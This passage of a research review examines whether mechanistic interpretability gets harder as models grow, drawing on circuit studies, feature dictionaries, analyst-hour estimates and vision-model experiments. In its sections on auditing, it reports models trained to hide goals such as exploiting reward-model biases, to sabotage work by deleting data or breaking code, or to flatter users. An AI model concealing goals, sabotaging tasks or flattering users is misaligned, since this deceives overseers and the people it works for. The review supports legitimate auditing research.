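In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied the tools that had worked on GPT-2 small to Chinchilla, a large model at the time. They studied how it answers multiple-choice exam questions. Chinchilla has to work out which option is correct and then find the letter next to it, and they investigated only the second step.

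The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model chose the right letter on 68% of multiple-choice questions, while the 1-billion and 7-billion versions scored 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing. Neither smaller version could therefore serve as a comparison. Comparing the 70-billion-parameter model's circuit with one in GPT-2 small can't separate the effect of model size from that of task difficulty. This problem will often arise because the behaviours people most want to explain in large models tend to be ones that small models lack.

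Lieberum and colleagues patched only 45 of the 5,200 components, 32 heads and 13 MLPs. They chose these by measuring how much each component directly adds to the score for the correct letter. One forward pass per prompt is enough to measure this, because a transformer's final scores for each possible token are, apart from a rescaling, the sum of what every head and MLP has added to the residual stream. Averaged over 128 prompts, the 45 components made up 80% of the total positive contribution. Per token, patching them took about 170 times as much compute as patching everything in GPT-2 small.

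Patching all 45 components at once, from one question into another with a different answer, recovered most of the model's performance on the first question, so the tools found the components that write the answer. The tools are worse at finding what feeds those components, because the shortlist ranks direct contributions. One head in layer 24 had a far larger effect when patched than its direct contribution suggested, because it mainly passes information about the correct option to other heads. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when patched, and the team had no satisfying explanation for this.

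The most interesting heads attend from the end of the prompt to the correct letter. Lieberum and colleagues showed that the information these heads use to choose a letter fits into three dimensions with no loss of performance. They guessed that those dimensions encode an item's place in a list, and tested this by changing the prompts. Changing the punctuation between the options made no significant difference. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads therefore use some general information and some that is tied to the usual letters. The team also tried numbers as labels, but Chinchilla did badly on those, so the test revealed little about the explanation.

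The team chose not to investigate much of what the study left unexplained. It did not examine how Chinchilla identifies the correct option. It treated each MLP as a single block, although an MLP contains thousands of neurons. It found several components that help restrict the answer to the four letters but did not pursue them. Its account of the earlier part of the circuit is preliminary. In a comment on Nanda's summary of the paper, a project member mentioned a hunch that some heads specialised in one letter were unfinished versions of the more general heads, but the team did not investigate it.

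None of these gaps is evidence that Chinchilla is hard to understand. The random-letter result is better evidence, because the team's prediction partly failed. But it would suggest that larger models are harder to understand only if explanations of small models usually passed equally demanding tests, and Lieberum and colleagues point out that earlier circuit studies mostly traced where information flows without working out what that information is.

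Nanda, a co-author, reported that nothing fundamentally broke at this scale, though the engineering was painful and the analysis took months of manual work. He guessed that circuits are messy in models of every size, so researchers could study that messiness in small models, where experiments are faster. The study covered only one model, so it can't confirm his guess, but it suggests that much of the extra difficulty was practical.

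### One method on two models

Two years later, Anthropic applied a single method to two models of different sizes. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on their 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then traced circuits in both. For the largest CLT on each model:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
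| Reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| L0 | 88 | 235 |
| Sparsity penalty | The same for every CLT size | Higher for larger CLTs |
| Text for training the CLT | Pretraining text only | Pretraining and fine-tuning text |

The extra features and tokens alone multiplied the training compute for Haiku's CLT by 16. That figure does not account for the model's width and depth, which Anthropic has not disclosed. The CLT's reconstruction was still worse, so the comparison is informative despite the unequal effort.

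The other differences weaken it somewhat. Ameisen and colleagues raised the penalty for larger CLTs on Haiku because L0 would otherwise have grown with CLT size. A higher penalty normally means fewer active features and more error, so it may account for some of Haiku's error. It can't explain Haiku's higher L0, but L0 counts active features across all layers, so a deeper model would have a higher total even if each layer were equally sparse. The 18-layer model's CLT covers 17 layers, and if Haiku had about 45, the two would have the same number of active features per layer. The text also matters, because the 18-layer model was never fine-tuned, whereas Haiku's CLT had to cover conversations with users as well as ordinary documents.

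The larger model was easier to read on one task, adding numbers below 100. Ameisen and colleagues found similar kinds of features in both models, such as ones for the last digit of the sum and ones for its approximate size, but chose Haiku for their main example because its patterns were clearer. The 18-layer model's features were less precise, possibly because it is slightly worse at the task (it got 98.6% of the sums right, and Haiku got all of them). However, Haiku's CLT also had more features for separating such patterns, so the extra clarity could come from the CLT.

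More effort on the dictionary didn't improve every measure either. In one test, the team applied the same disturbance to the 18-layer model and its CLT-based copy and compared how it spread through later layers. Their responses were fairly similar one layer later, but increasingly less similar after that. The largest dictionaries did slightly worse than smaller ones, despite better reconstructions. Extra effort can therefore lower the score on this measure, so the argument from unequal effort doesn't apply here.

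A larger budget also doesn't help with something the method leaves out. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The attribution graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because of a feature active on the text after that letter. It didn't show how the model had picked out 1945, because that step depends on attention, which the method holds fixed. A separate manual investigation found three features that respond to the correct option, and interventions confirmed that they matter, but the team's explanation of how they work remains partly conjecture. Lieberum and colleagues had learned more about this step in Chinchilla with older tools, because they studied the attention heads directly. Comparing the two studies by interpretation compute would therefore greatly overstate what the Haiku study found on this question.

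Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some of the other prompts presumably failed because the important computation happened in attention, and adding features would not fix that. Others might improve with a larger CLT or one trained on different text. For example, when someone asked Haiku for malware in scrambled capital letters, nearly everything in the graph at those words was reconstruction error, so the team couldn't trace why Haiku refused. The request was unlike most of the CLT's training text.

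The one-quarter figure is also an informal estimate for one model. The researchers picked the prompts and decided which results counted as satisfying, and they describe the cases they published as a biased sample. Even in those cases, the explanation covers only a small fraction of what the model does on the prompt. Without a rate for the 18-layer model on the same prompts, the figure isn't enough to show that Haiku is harder to understand than a smaller model.

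### The same tasks at several sizes

Two other studies applied the same procedure to several models on the same tasks, which removes some of these problems. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The four simple tasks were the John and Mary task, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, completing a year so that it comes after an earlier one, and making a verb agree with its subject. All the models except the smallest ended up about equally good at them.

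For each model and task, the team scored every connection with a gradient-based method, then looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance. On the John and Mary task, models with 160 million or more parameters appeared to use much the same algorithm. Some heads detect which name occurs twice, others use that information to direct attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. The main steps usually accounted for more than half of the relevant effect at every size, although the smallest of these models lacked one type of head that the others used.

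The number of components in the circuits rose with model size on all four tasks, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9. With only five models, a correlation of 0.6 or 0.7 could easily be chance, so the trend is convincing mainly for the task with years, where the correlation was 0.9. If the trend is real, understanding the algorithm in a small model will help an analyst understand a large one, but the analyst will find more components performing each function.

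The search takes the same number of passes at every model size, but each pass takes more compute in a larger model, so the largest model took about 40 times as much compute per checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training) as the smallest. Tigges and colleagues left out the Pythia models with 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters because of the compute required. When they tested whether the algorithm stayed the same during training, they used every checkpoint for the 160-million-parameter model and about a third of them for the larger models.

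Tigges and colleagues worked out the circuit for a 160-million-parameter model, then measured how well larger models fitted the same steps. This saves a great deal of analysis, but it is better at confirming that a large model shares a small model's algorithm than at finding something new in the large one. They caution that harder tasks, which small models can't do, might allow a greater variety of algorithms.

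Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, makes the stronger claim that how concentrated a model's circuits are depends more on the design of its attention than on its size. The study compares three Pythia models with three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. In Pythia, every head has its own keys and values, which determine what it can attend to and what it copies. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which six or seven heads share one set of keys and values. This saves memory, and many recent models do something similar.

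Venkatesh removed heads one after another, starting with the most important, until performance on a task fell by 80%. Besides the John and Mary task, the study tested induction (continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the prompt) and recall of simple facts. The table gives the number of removals each model needed:

| Task | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
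|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Induction | No working circuit | 22 | 28 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Facts known to all three models in the family | 135 | 50 | 93 | 1 or 8 | 1 | 1 |

The paper gives two different figures, one and eight, for the factual recall circuit in the smallest Qwen model. Only eight fits its claim that this circuit suddenly narrows to a single point between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

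Within each family, Venkatesh found no steady trend with size in the number of components that must be removed before a model stops working. Tigges and colleagues found growing circuits in Pythia, but they counted the components a model needs to keep working. These results are compatible because a circuit with thirty components can fail after losing only one.

The choice of facts also changed the result enough to support very different conclusions. Pythia 6.9B needed 93 removals on the 84 facts that all three Pythia models knew, but only 4 on the 357 facts that it knew itself. When each model is tested on the facts it knew itself, the number of removals falls with size from 135 to 36 to 4, so by this measure factual recall becomes much more concentrated in larger Pythia models.

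Part of the large gap between the families comes from the unit of counting. Removing one shared set of values in Qwen2.5 disables every head that uses it. If each removal hits a different set, the six removals for induction in Qwen2.5 7B disable 42 heads, compared with 28 in Pythia 6.9B. On the John and Mary task, one removal disables six or seven heads, more than had to be removed in any Pythia model. When we count individual heads, Qwen2.5 still looks much more concentrated than Pythia only on factual recall.

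Even there, the result may have a less interesting explanation than a compact circuit for facts. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical heads for both factual recall and the John and Mary task are in the very first layer, and removing a quarter or half of that layer's attention might damage almost anything the model does. Venkatesh checked that removing heads in other layers did no such harm, which shows that the location matters. Measuring the damage on unrelated text would help show whether the heads are specific to these tasks. The study also doesn't work out what these heads compute.

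Every model went through the same procedure, with 20 sentences used to score each head on the John and Mary task, but the larger models required more compute. Pythia 6.9B has 1,024 heads, compared with 144 in the 160-million-parameter model, and each pass through it takes more compute, so scoring all its heads took about 300 times as much compute per token. With an equal compute budget, the ranking of heads in the larger model would have been less reliable, and more heads might have been removed before the model failed. Using the same procedure seems fairer for comparing circuits, but it leaves open how the results would change under a fixed compute budget.

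Venkatesh also acknowledges that the two families differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, so their attention design may not be the cause. Testing that would require pairs of models trained the same way, one with shared keys and values and one without.

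## Human working time and automated analysts

Few public statements describe the labour behind a circuit. Nanda said that the Chinchilla study took months of manual work, and Anthropic estimated a few hours per circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If "months" means one person working for three months, the Chinchilla study took about 500 hours, or roughly a hundred times as long as a Haiku circuit. We can infer almost nothing about the two models from this ratio, because the Chinchilla figure covers a whole project, including the engineering. The Haiku figure covers only the time needed to make sense of a graph, after a large team had built the dictionary, the tracing software and the interface for reading graphs.

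### Records of analyst hours

Papers rarely report working time, and surveys of them rarely record it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, used a standard form to record the type of network, the technique, whether the code is public, and the scale of the models tested. The form had no entry for hours or compute, so it can show which model sizes researchers have studied but not how much work they did on each.

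*The Story is Not the Science* (2026), a paper on evaluating interpretability research by running its code, reports hours only for checking finished work. Evaluating a replication of a known circuit took 1.0 hour, an answer to an open-ended question 2.3 hours, and a code repository written by people 3.35 hours. The human-written repositories took longest because they had more code and more complicated documentation. These are properties of the write-up, and a study of a small model can also have a lot of code and complicated documentation.

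The hours spent on an analysis also depend on when researchers decide to stop. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes the usual manual routine. In one example, researchers studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. They wrote a set of such sentences and a second set that gave the model no reason to avoid earlier years. They traced the comparison to MLPs in late layers, then looked for the earlier components that supply the year. Researchers repeat this process with slightly different prompts, or at a finer level of detail, "until they are satisfied". Nobody defines what counts as satisfied, so a team that expects a large model to be messy might accept a rougher explanation and finish sooner, and the low number of hours would then make the model look easy to understand.

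Every paper has an author count, but it doesn't measure working time. Ameisen and colleagues list 27 authors and mark eight as core contributors. Lindsey and colleagues' companion paper came out on the same day with the same 27 names, so adding the two author lists gives 54 although only 27 people did the work. A headcount also doesn't show how many weeks each person spent, or how those weeks were divided between the 18-layer model and Haiku. Contribution statements show who did what, but seldom for how long. Venkatesh is the only author of a study of six models, but the study measured how easily circuits break and did not work out what the important heads compute, so it isn't evidence that interpretation takes very little analyst time.

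### Which work grows with the model

Reading time grows with the size of the attribution graph, which depends on both the model and the prompt. The usual pruning cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, too many to take in at once.

The L0 figures from the two Anthropic models give a rough idea of how the number of features to read grows with prompt length. If pruning always removed nine nodes in ten, a ten-token prompt would leave about 88 features in the 18-layer model and 235 in Haiku, and a thousand-token prompt would leave about 8,800 and 23,500. The number of possible links grows roughly with the square of the number of features. Real graphs may grow more slowly, because much of a long prompt often has little to do with the next word.

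Prompt length matters far more than model size in this calculation. Although prompt length isn't a property of the model, it tends to rise with model size because people want to study long chains of reasoning in models that can produce them. Anthropic says that moving from prompts of tens of words to reasoning chains of thousands will require better methods and perhaps AI help to interpret the results.

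Researchers could hold reading time constant by pruning Haiku's graphs harder. Matching the size of the 18-layer model's pruned graphs would take about 27-fold pruning instead of tenfold, and would presumably lose more than 20% of the behaviour. The analyst would spend the same time on each model but get a less complete explanation of Haiku.

Labelling work grows with the number of features, and researchers usually give larger models larger feature dictionaries. However, Anthropic found that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as large in Haiku as in a smaller model. An analyst who has labelled Haiku's feature for smallness in English may not need to label another for French or Chinese. If this holds for other kinds of concept, a larger model could need fewer labels per concept while representing more concepts.

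Other work has no obvious reason to take longer on a larger model. The time needed to choose a behaviour, write contrasting prompts, decide which result would refute an explanation and write up the findings depends mostly on how complicated the behaviour is. An analyst may even be able to work out an algorithm in a small model and then check for it in larger ones, as Tigges and colleagues found.

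Engineering work can make a larger model slower to study even if its circuits are no more complicated. TransformerLens, a software library that Nanda originally developed, lets researchers save, change or remove activations while a model such as GPT-2 is running. With a small model that the library supports, researchers can spend most of an hour on analysis. With a model that needs several graphics cards and custom code, they spend part of that hour getting the experiment to run.

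### Audits with a time limit

A time-limited audit reverses the manual routine by fixing the hours and measuring what the auditors find. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a particular problem, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. The organisers know the problem, so they can score the auditors.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed such games in a 2025 paper. They trained a version of Claude to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting the biases of reward models, the auxiliary models that score a language model's answers during training. The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked, and human research teams tried to uncover it. Interpretability methods revealed features for appeasing the reward models' biases.

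A few games like this cannot show how the human working time needed changes with model size. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a later Anthropic project from 2025, points out that people can't replay a game once they know the answer. Auditors also differ in skill, and recruiting enough experts for reliable statistics is nearly impossible. Comparing a small and a large model with the same hidden goal would therefore require a different team for each, and a difference between the teams could be mistaken for a difference between the models.

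In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran an auditing game with five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and two were benign. An automated agent first held test conversations with the models, using about 700 starting instructions, and produced about 2,100 transcripts. One researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

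The auditor identified all five correctly, with over 97% confidence for the saboteurs and a probability of sabotage below 50% for the benign models. Two hours is 24 minutes per model, or about three seconds per transcript if the auditor had read all 2,100. The auditor instead looked through those with the highest scores for concerning behaviour.

Without the auditor, the automated agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had nearly always marked individual transcripts of sabotage correctly, but it lost the evidence when it averaged the scores and summarised thousands of transcripts. Two hours of human reading raised the number caught from one to three, with the same models and transcripts.

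This is a clear but small example of analyst hours changing a result. One person played one game, and someone guessing at random would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. The auditor also does this job in Anthropic's real audits, so the two hours were an expert's, and another person might have needed longer. The saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did. Most importantly for interpretability, the auditor only had to recognise bad behaviour, not explain how the model produced it, so a correct verdict after 24 minutes doesn't mean that 24 minutes is enough to understand a model.

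### Labelling features with language models

Labelling was the first part of the analyst's job that researchers automated on a large scale. OpenAI researchers introduced a procedure for labelling neurons in 2023, and *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes it as the standard way to label SAE features too. A language model summarises what the passages that activate a feature have in common. In the original scoring step, called simulation, a language model then uses the summary to predict how strongly the feature responds to each token in new text.

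Simulation takes a lot of compute and only works well with a fairly large language model. Later methods give the model easier tasks. In detection, the model classifies a passage by whether it activates the feature anywhere, so a 32-token passage requires one yes-or-no answer instead of 32 numbers. In fuzzing, the model classifies a highlighted token by whether it activates the feature.

Even so, the cost of labelling a whole dictionary adds up. The table shows this cost for dictionaries from earlier sections, at Chen and colleagues' rate of a little over two cents per feature. The last column assumes, purely for illustration, that a person could label one feature a minute.

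| Dictionary | Features | Automated descriptions | A person at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT for Llama-3.2-1B | 524,288 | $12,300 | 8,700 hours |
| Largest SAE for GPT-4 | 16 million | $375,000 | 270,000 hours |
| Largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | $700,000 | 500,000 hours |
| SAE large enough for concepts found once in a billion tokens | 1 billion | $23 million | 17 million hours |

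At that pace, labeling the Haiku dictionary would take 250 people a year. A large company could afford to automate the labeling, but few universities could. Companies and universities would both probably do better to label features only as questions come up, as Chen and colleagues did.

The saving also depends on whether automated judgements match human ones, which varies with the language model. In one comparison on 56 features from a 135-million-parameter model, Paulo and Belrose asked raters to pick the one passage out of five that did not activate a feature. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on each feature had a correlation of 0.84 with that of human raters. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. A method based on a 22-million-parameter model had a correlation of 0.48 with the human results.

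The features seemed less interpretable when language models analysed them than when people did, and much less so when the model was weak. This could bias comparisons between networks of different sizes. Gao and colleagues had the impression that GPT-4's features were more complex than those of small models. If so, a weak labeller might explain a small model's features adequately but fail on GPT-4's, and the low scores would reflect the labeller's limits. A test on one 135-million-parameter model can't rule this out.

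### Investigator agents

Labelling is a narrow task that a language model repeats many times, whereas an investigator agent is a language model that decides what to examine next. It can talk to the subject model, use interpretability tools, form a hypothesis and test it. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic researchers gave such an agent the same hidden-goal model they had earlier given to human teams. In one run, the agent used interpretability tools to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model.

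A single agent uncovered the hidden goal 13% of the time and often fixated on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The subject model was the same in both cases, so the increase came from the extra effort and the way the findings were combined. If one team had reported 13% for a small model and another had reported 42% for a large one, readers might well have concluded that the large model was easier to understand.

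The gain is smaller than it could have been. Runs from the same starting point differ only by chance, so the probability that at least one of $n$ finds the goal is

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^n,$$

which is 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. If the researchers pooled more than about four, the combined system must sometimes have had the right answer and failed to recognise it. Something similar happened in the sabotage audit, where the summary left out evidence that the agent had already found. Finding the evidence gets easier with more runs, but someone still has to pick it out from everything else. In these games the organisers know the answer. In a real audit nobody does, so extra runs may also produce more wrong hypotheses that are hard to dismiss.

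The exact figures warrant some caution because the researchers developed and tested the agent on the same hidden-goal model. They took steps to avoid overfitting, but the agent may do worse on a new model. They also warn against treating agents as substitutes for people, since the agents sometimes lose track of a long investigation in ways a human auditor wouldn't.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used many more subject models and set a fixed limit on the investigator's effort. The team trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secret loyalty to a country. The investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could write 25,000 tokens per run and then make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess matched the hidden behaviour. The team ran it 16 times on every model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs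 per set, which is more than any human team could do.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool, which had the subject model continue varied raw-text openings written by a second language model, raised this to 58.0%. The same technique without the second model gave no improvement. SAEs and a method for reading predictions from the middle of the network also helped little. A technique that altered activations to make the model more honest lowered success to 22.3%.

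The 25,000-token limit did not include the tools' output. A tool that writes many prompts and runs the subject model on all of them does more work within the same limit, so part of the rise in success from 35.5% to 58.0% may come from this uncounted work. But extra work wasn't enough by itself. Another tool gave the agent transcripts from an earlier automated audit with 106 starting instructions per model, and success fell slightly, to 30.9%.

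The results also varied greatly among the 56 models, although all had the same architecture and number of parameters and the agent had the same token limit on each. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from example conversations. The best tool succeeded in about 85% of runs on the models trained with documents. The overall average of 58% implies about 31% for the others. A difference in training can therefore matter more than any effect of size that researchers have measured so far, and models from different developers usually differ in both training and size.

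The weak results for SAEs seem to conflict with the hidden-goal experiment, in which interpretability tools were important to success. The subject models, the agents and the other tools all differed, so it is hard to say why. Sheshadri and colleagues give a partial explanation, which is that a tool can produce useful evidence without the agent making good use of it. Their agent sometimes used a tool too little, failed to separate signal from noise, or couldn't turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A better analyst, human or automated, might get more out of the same SAE, so a low success rate can reflect the model, the tool or the analyst.

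Researchers could in principle keep buying more hours of automated analysis. Anthropic has built teams of Claude-based researchers that propose ideas, run experiments and share their findings, and it says adding more of them is far easier and cheaper than hiring people. It intends them for well-specified problems, which would leave its human researchers more time for vaguer ones. Much of interpretability is vague because researchers often have no agreed test of whether an explanation is right.

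*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that research agents will make systematic errors that nobody notices on such tasks, even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone. People make errors too, but the paper predicts that the problem will be worse with agents. If so, automation moves human work from producing explanations to checking them. At the hour per evaluation given above for replications, checking 100 automated circuit studies would take 100 hours. Total analyst hours could even rise as automated analysis gets cheaper.

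### What an analyst hour buys

Even carefully recorded human hours would be hard to compare across years, partly because ordinary software has improved. In 2023, researchers tracing a circuit often had to write much of the code. Since May 2025, anyone has been able to use tools released by Anthropic to generate attribution graphs for some open models through a web page.

AI agents have more quickly changed how much an analyst can do in an hour. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures their ability by the 50% time horizon. Its regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines this as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an agent has a predicted 50% chance of completing. METR estimates a horizon of about four minutes for the original GPT-4, released in March 2023. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues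 (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with answers that can be checked.

They also find that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year. An earlier METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a little over a threefold increase per year. An analyst who could perhaps have delegated writing a short function in 2023 can delegate writing the code for a whole set of patching experiments in 2026.

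An analyst hour hasn't become 400 times as productive, even though AI time horizons have grown 400-fold, from four minutes to 27 hours. An analyst needs results that are right more than half the time, and in February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours at 50% reliability but only about one hour at 80%. Equal multiples also don't represent equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

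Work inside companies is also messier than benchmark tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared time horizons at 80% reliability with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The estimates based on METR's work were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Progress has been slower where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Designing a good test of a circuit explanation requires much the same skill.

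A simple calculation shows how much the remaining human work matters. Suppose that a share $p$ of an analyst's time goes on tasks that agents can do, such as writing code, and that agents cut the analyst's time on those tasks by a factor of $s$. An hour then achieves

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

times as much as before. With 60% of the time on such tasks and a tenfold saving, that is about 2.2 times as much. With a 400-fold saving it is still only 2.5, because the analyst spends the other 40% reading graphs and deciding what they mean.

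The only broad estimate of actual research speed is of a similar size. METR examined how much AI was accelerating AI research at Anthropic in October 2026. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also covers AI research as a whole, where computing power can limit progress as well as working time, so interpretability could have sped up by more or less.

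We can be fairly confident that an analyst hour accomplishes more in a later study, but not about how much more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, whereas plausible errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. On the invented 60% split with a tenfold saving, 40 analyst hours in 2026 would do the work of about 87 in 2023. Comparing a small model studied for 40 hours in 2023 with a large one studied for 40 hours in 2026 would therefore give the large model the equivalent of more than twice the effort.

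## Experiments that hold effort fixed

Researchers can avoid this problem by studying small and large networks in the same experiment, with the same method and the same amount of work on each. Time-limited audits fix the number of hours one investigator spends on each network. In a much larger experiment, nearly two thousand crowd workers shared the work of judging parts of vision models.

### Nine vision models

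*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared how well people can tell what a single unit responds to in nine image-recognition networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. A unit is usually one channel of a layer, which detects the same visual pattern anywhere in the image. To test the effect of training data, the study included two designs in two versions each, one trained on about a million images and the other on 400 million.

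For each unit, the team found the images that activate it most and least strongly. A worker saw nine strongly activating images on the right of the screen, nine weakly activating ones on the left, and two new images in the middle. One of the new images activates the unit strongly and the other weakly, and the worker had to pick the strong one. The instructions did not say what the unit detects, but a worker who noticed feathers in every image on the right, for example, could look for feathers in the middle pair. The unit's score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50%.

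Each worker completed at least five practice trials, then 40 real trials mixed with five obvious ones to catch people who weren't paying attention. The team drew 84 units at random from each model and had 30 people judge each unit, so every model received 84 × 30 = 2,520 usable answers from 63 workers. Across the whole experiment, including its variations, the team collected over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and 76,000 of those answers passed the quality checks.

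All nine models scored about 80%, and most of the differences between them could have been due to chance. Neither more parameters nor more training images raised the score. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

The experiment could easily have missed a true difference of three or four percentage points between two models. The team chose the number of units to detect differences of 10 points, which it considered large enough to matter in practice. In its pilot study, the standard deviation was about 15 points. With that much variation between units, the average over 84 units has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the difference between two models' averages has a standard error of about 2.3 points.

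The 80% accuracy also comes from the easiest version of the task. When the team chose middle images that activated the unit slightly less extremely, accuracy fell sharply. They tried this on only two of the nine models, so the models might differ more on a harder task.

In another version, the reference images were synthetic. A program adjusted random noise until it activated the unit as strongly as possible. Earlier researchers had tuned this technique on GoogLeNet, so using the same settings everywhere would have favoured that model. Zimmermann and colleagues instead searched for suitable settings for each unit. Making one batch of images took between 2 and 90 minutes on a graphics card, depending mostly on the layer's width. Compute therefore varied between units, although human effort was the same for each. Equal compute might have given the units in wide layers worse images, making those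 units look harder to understand.

### Effort per unit and effort per model

The design also equalises the human effort per model, but only because the team judged a sample. A larger model usually has more units, so a sample of 84 leaves more of it unread. Suppose, with invented sizes, that a small network has 1,000 units and a large one has 10,000:

| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
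| Units judged | 84 | 84 |
| Share of all units | 8.4% | 0.84% |
| Chance of including at least one of ten particular units | 58% | 8% |
| Answers needed to judge every unit | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| Cost of judging every unit | $3,600 | $36,000 |

The last row uses Zimmermann and colleagues' estimate that judging all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000, or $3.60 per unit.

The unread units hardly matter for the average score, because a random sample of 84 estimates the average of 10,000 units about as precisely as the average of 1,000. But they matter a great deal to someone looking for something rare, such as ten units involved in an unwanted behaviour, and they also matter to someone who wants to understand the whole network. If one unit in five is unreadable in both networks, the scores are equal, but the small network has 200 unreadable units and the large one has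 2,000.

Spreading the same total effort of 2,520 answers over every unit would not help much, because each unit in the small network would get two or three answers and about three-quarters of the units in the large network would get none. The result for the nine vision models therefore means that a typical unit is about equally easy to read in models of different sizes, but reading every unit still takes more work in a model with more units.

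### Automated replications

An automated judge can read every unit. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the workers with DreamSim, a program that rates how similar two images look to people. They calculate the chance of a correct answer as

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)\big),$$

where $\Delta_+$ is how much more the strongly activating middle image resembles the strong references than the weak ones, and $\Delta_-$ is the same quantity for the other middle image. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The team set the constant $\alpha$ using 5% of the units that people had judged. The automated averages for the nine models had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ones. For single units the correlation was 0.80, and noise in the human answers would have limited even a perfect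 method to about 0.82.

The team then scored more than 70 million units in 835 vision models, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human workers. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. More accurate image classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. A well-designed small network can be more accurate than a larger one, however, so this pattern may not hold for size. Units in wider layers tended to score higher, so increasing a network's size by widening its layers may even raise scores, though the team warns that something else about those layers could be responsible.

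Most of the difference between models came from their worst units. The best units scored about 0.95 in every model, while some models had a large group of units that scored close to chance. This study removes the sampling problem, but it doesn't hold effort equal across models, because a model with more units took more compute to score. The average model had about 84,000 units, a thousand times as many as the workers had judged in each of the nine models.

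The intruder test that Paulo and Belrose gave to people is a similar experiment for language models. Human raters picked the odd passage out of five 65% of the time, but all the features came from one small model, so the test doesn't compare model sizes.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) includes a small comparison of models of different widths. For 100 random neurons from each model, GPT-4o-mini described the text that activated the neuron most strongly, then used its description to predict which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron. Guessing would score 0.5. The narrowest ordinary model scored 0.565, a wider one 0.605, and one as wide as the paper's sparse model 0.667. The difference between the first two is within the margin of error, but the widest model does seem somewhat easier to interpret than the narrowest. The sparse model, in which only a few neurons are active at a time, scored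 0.866, so design made a bigger difference than width.

### Scores on untrained networks

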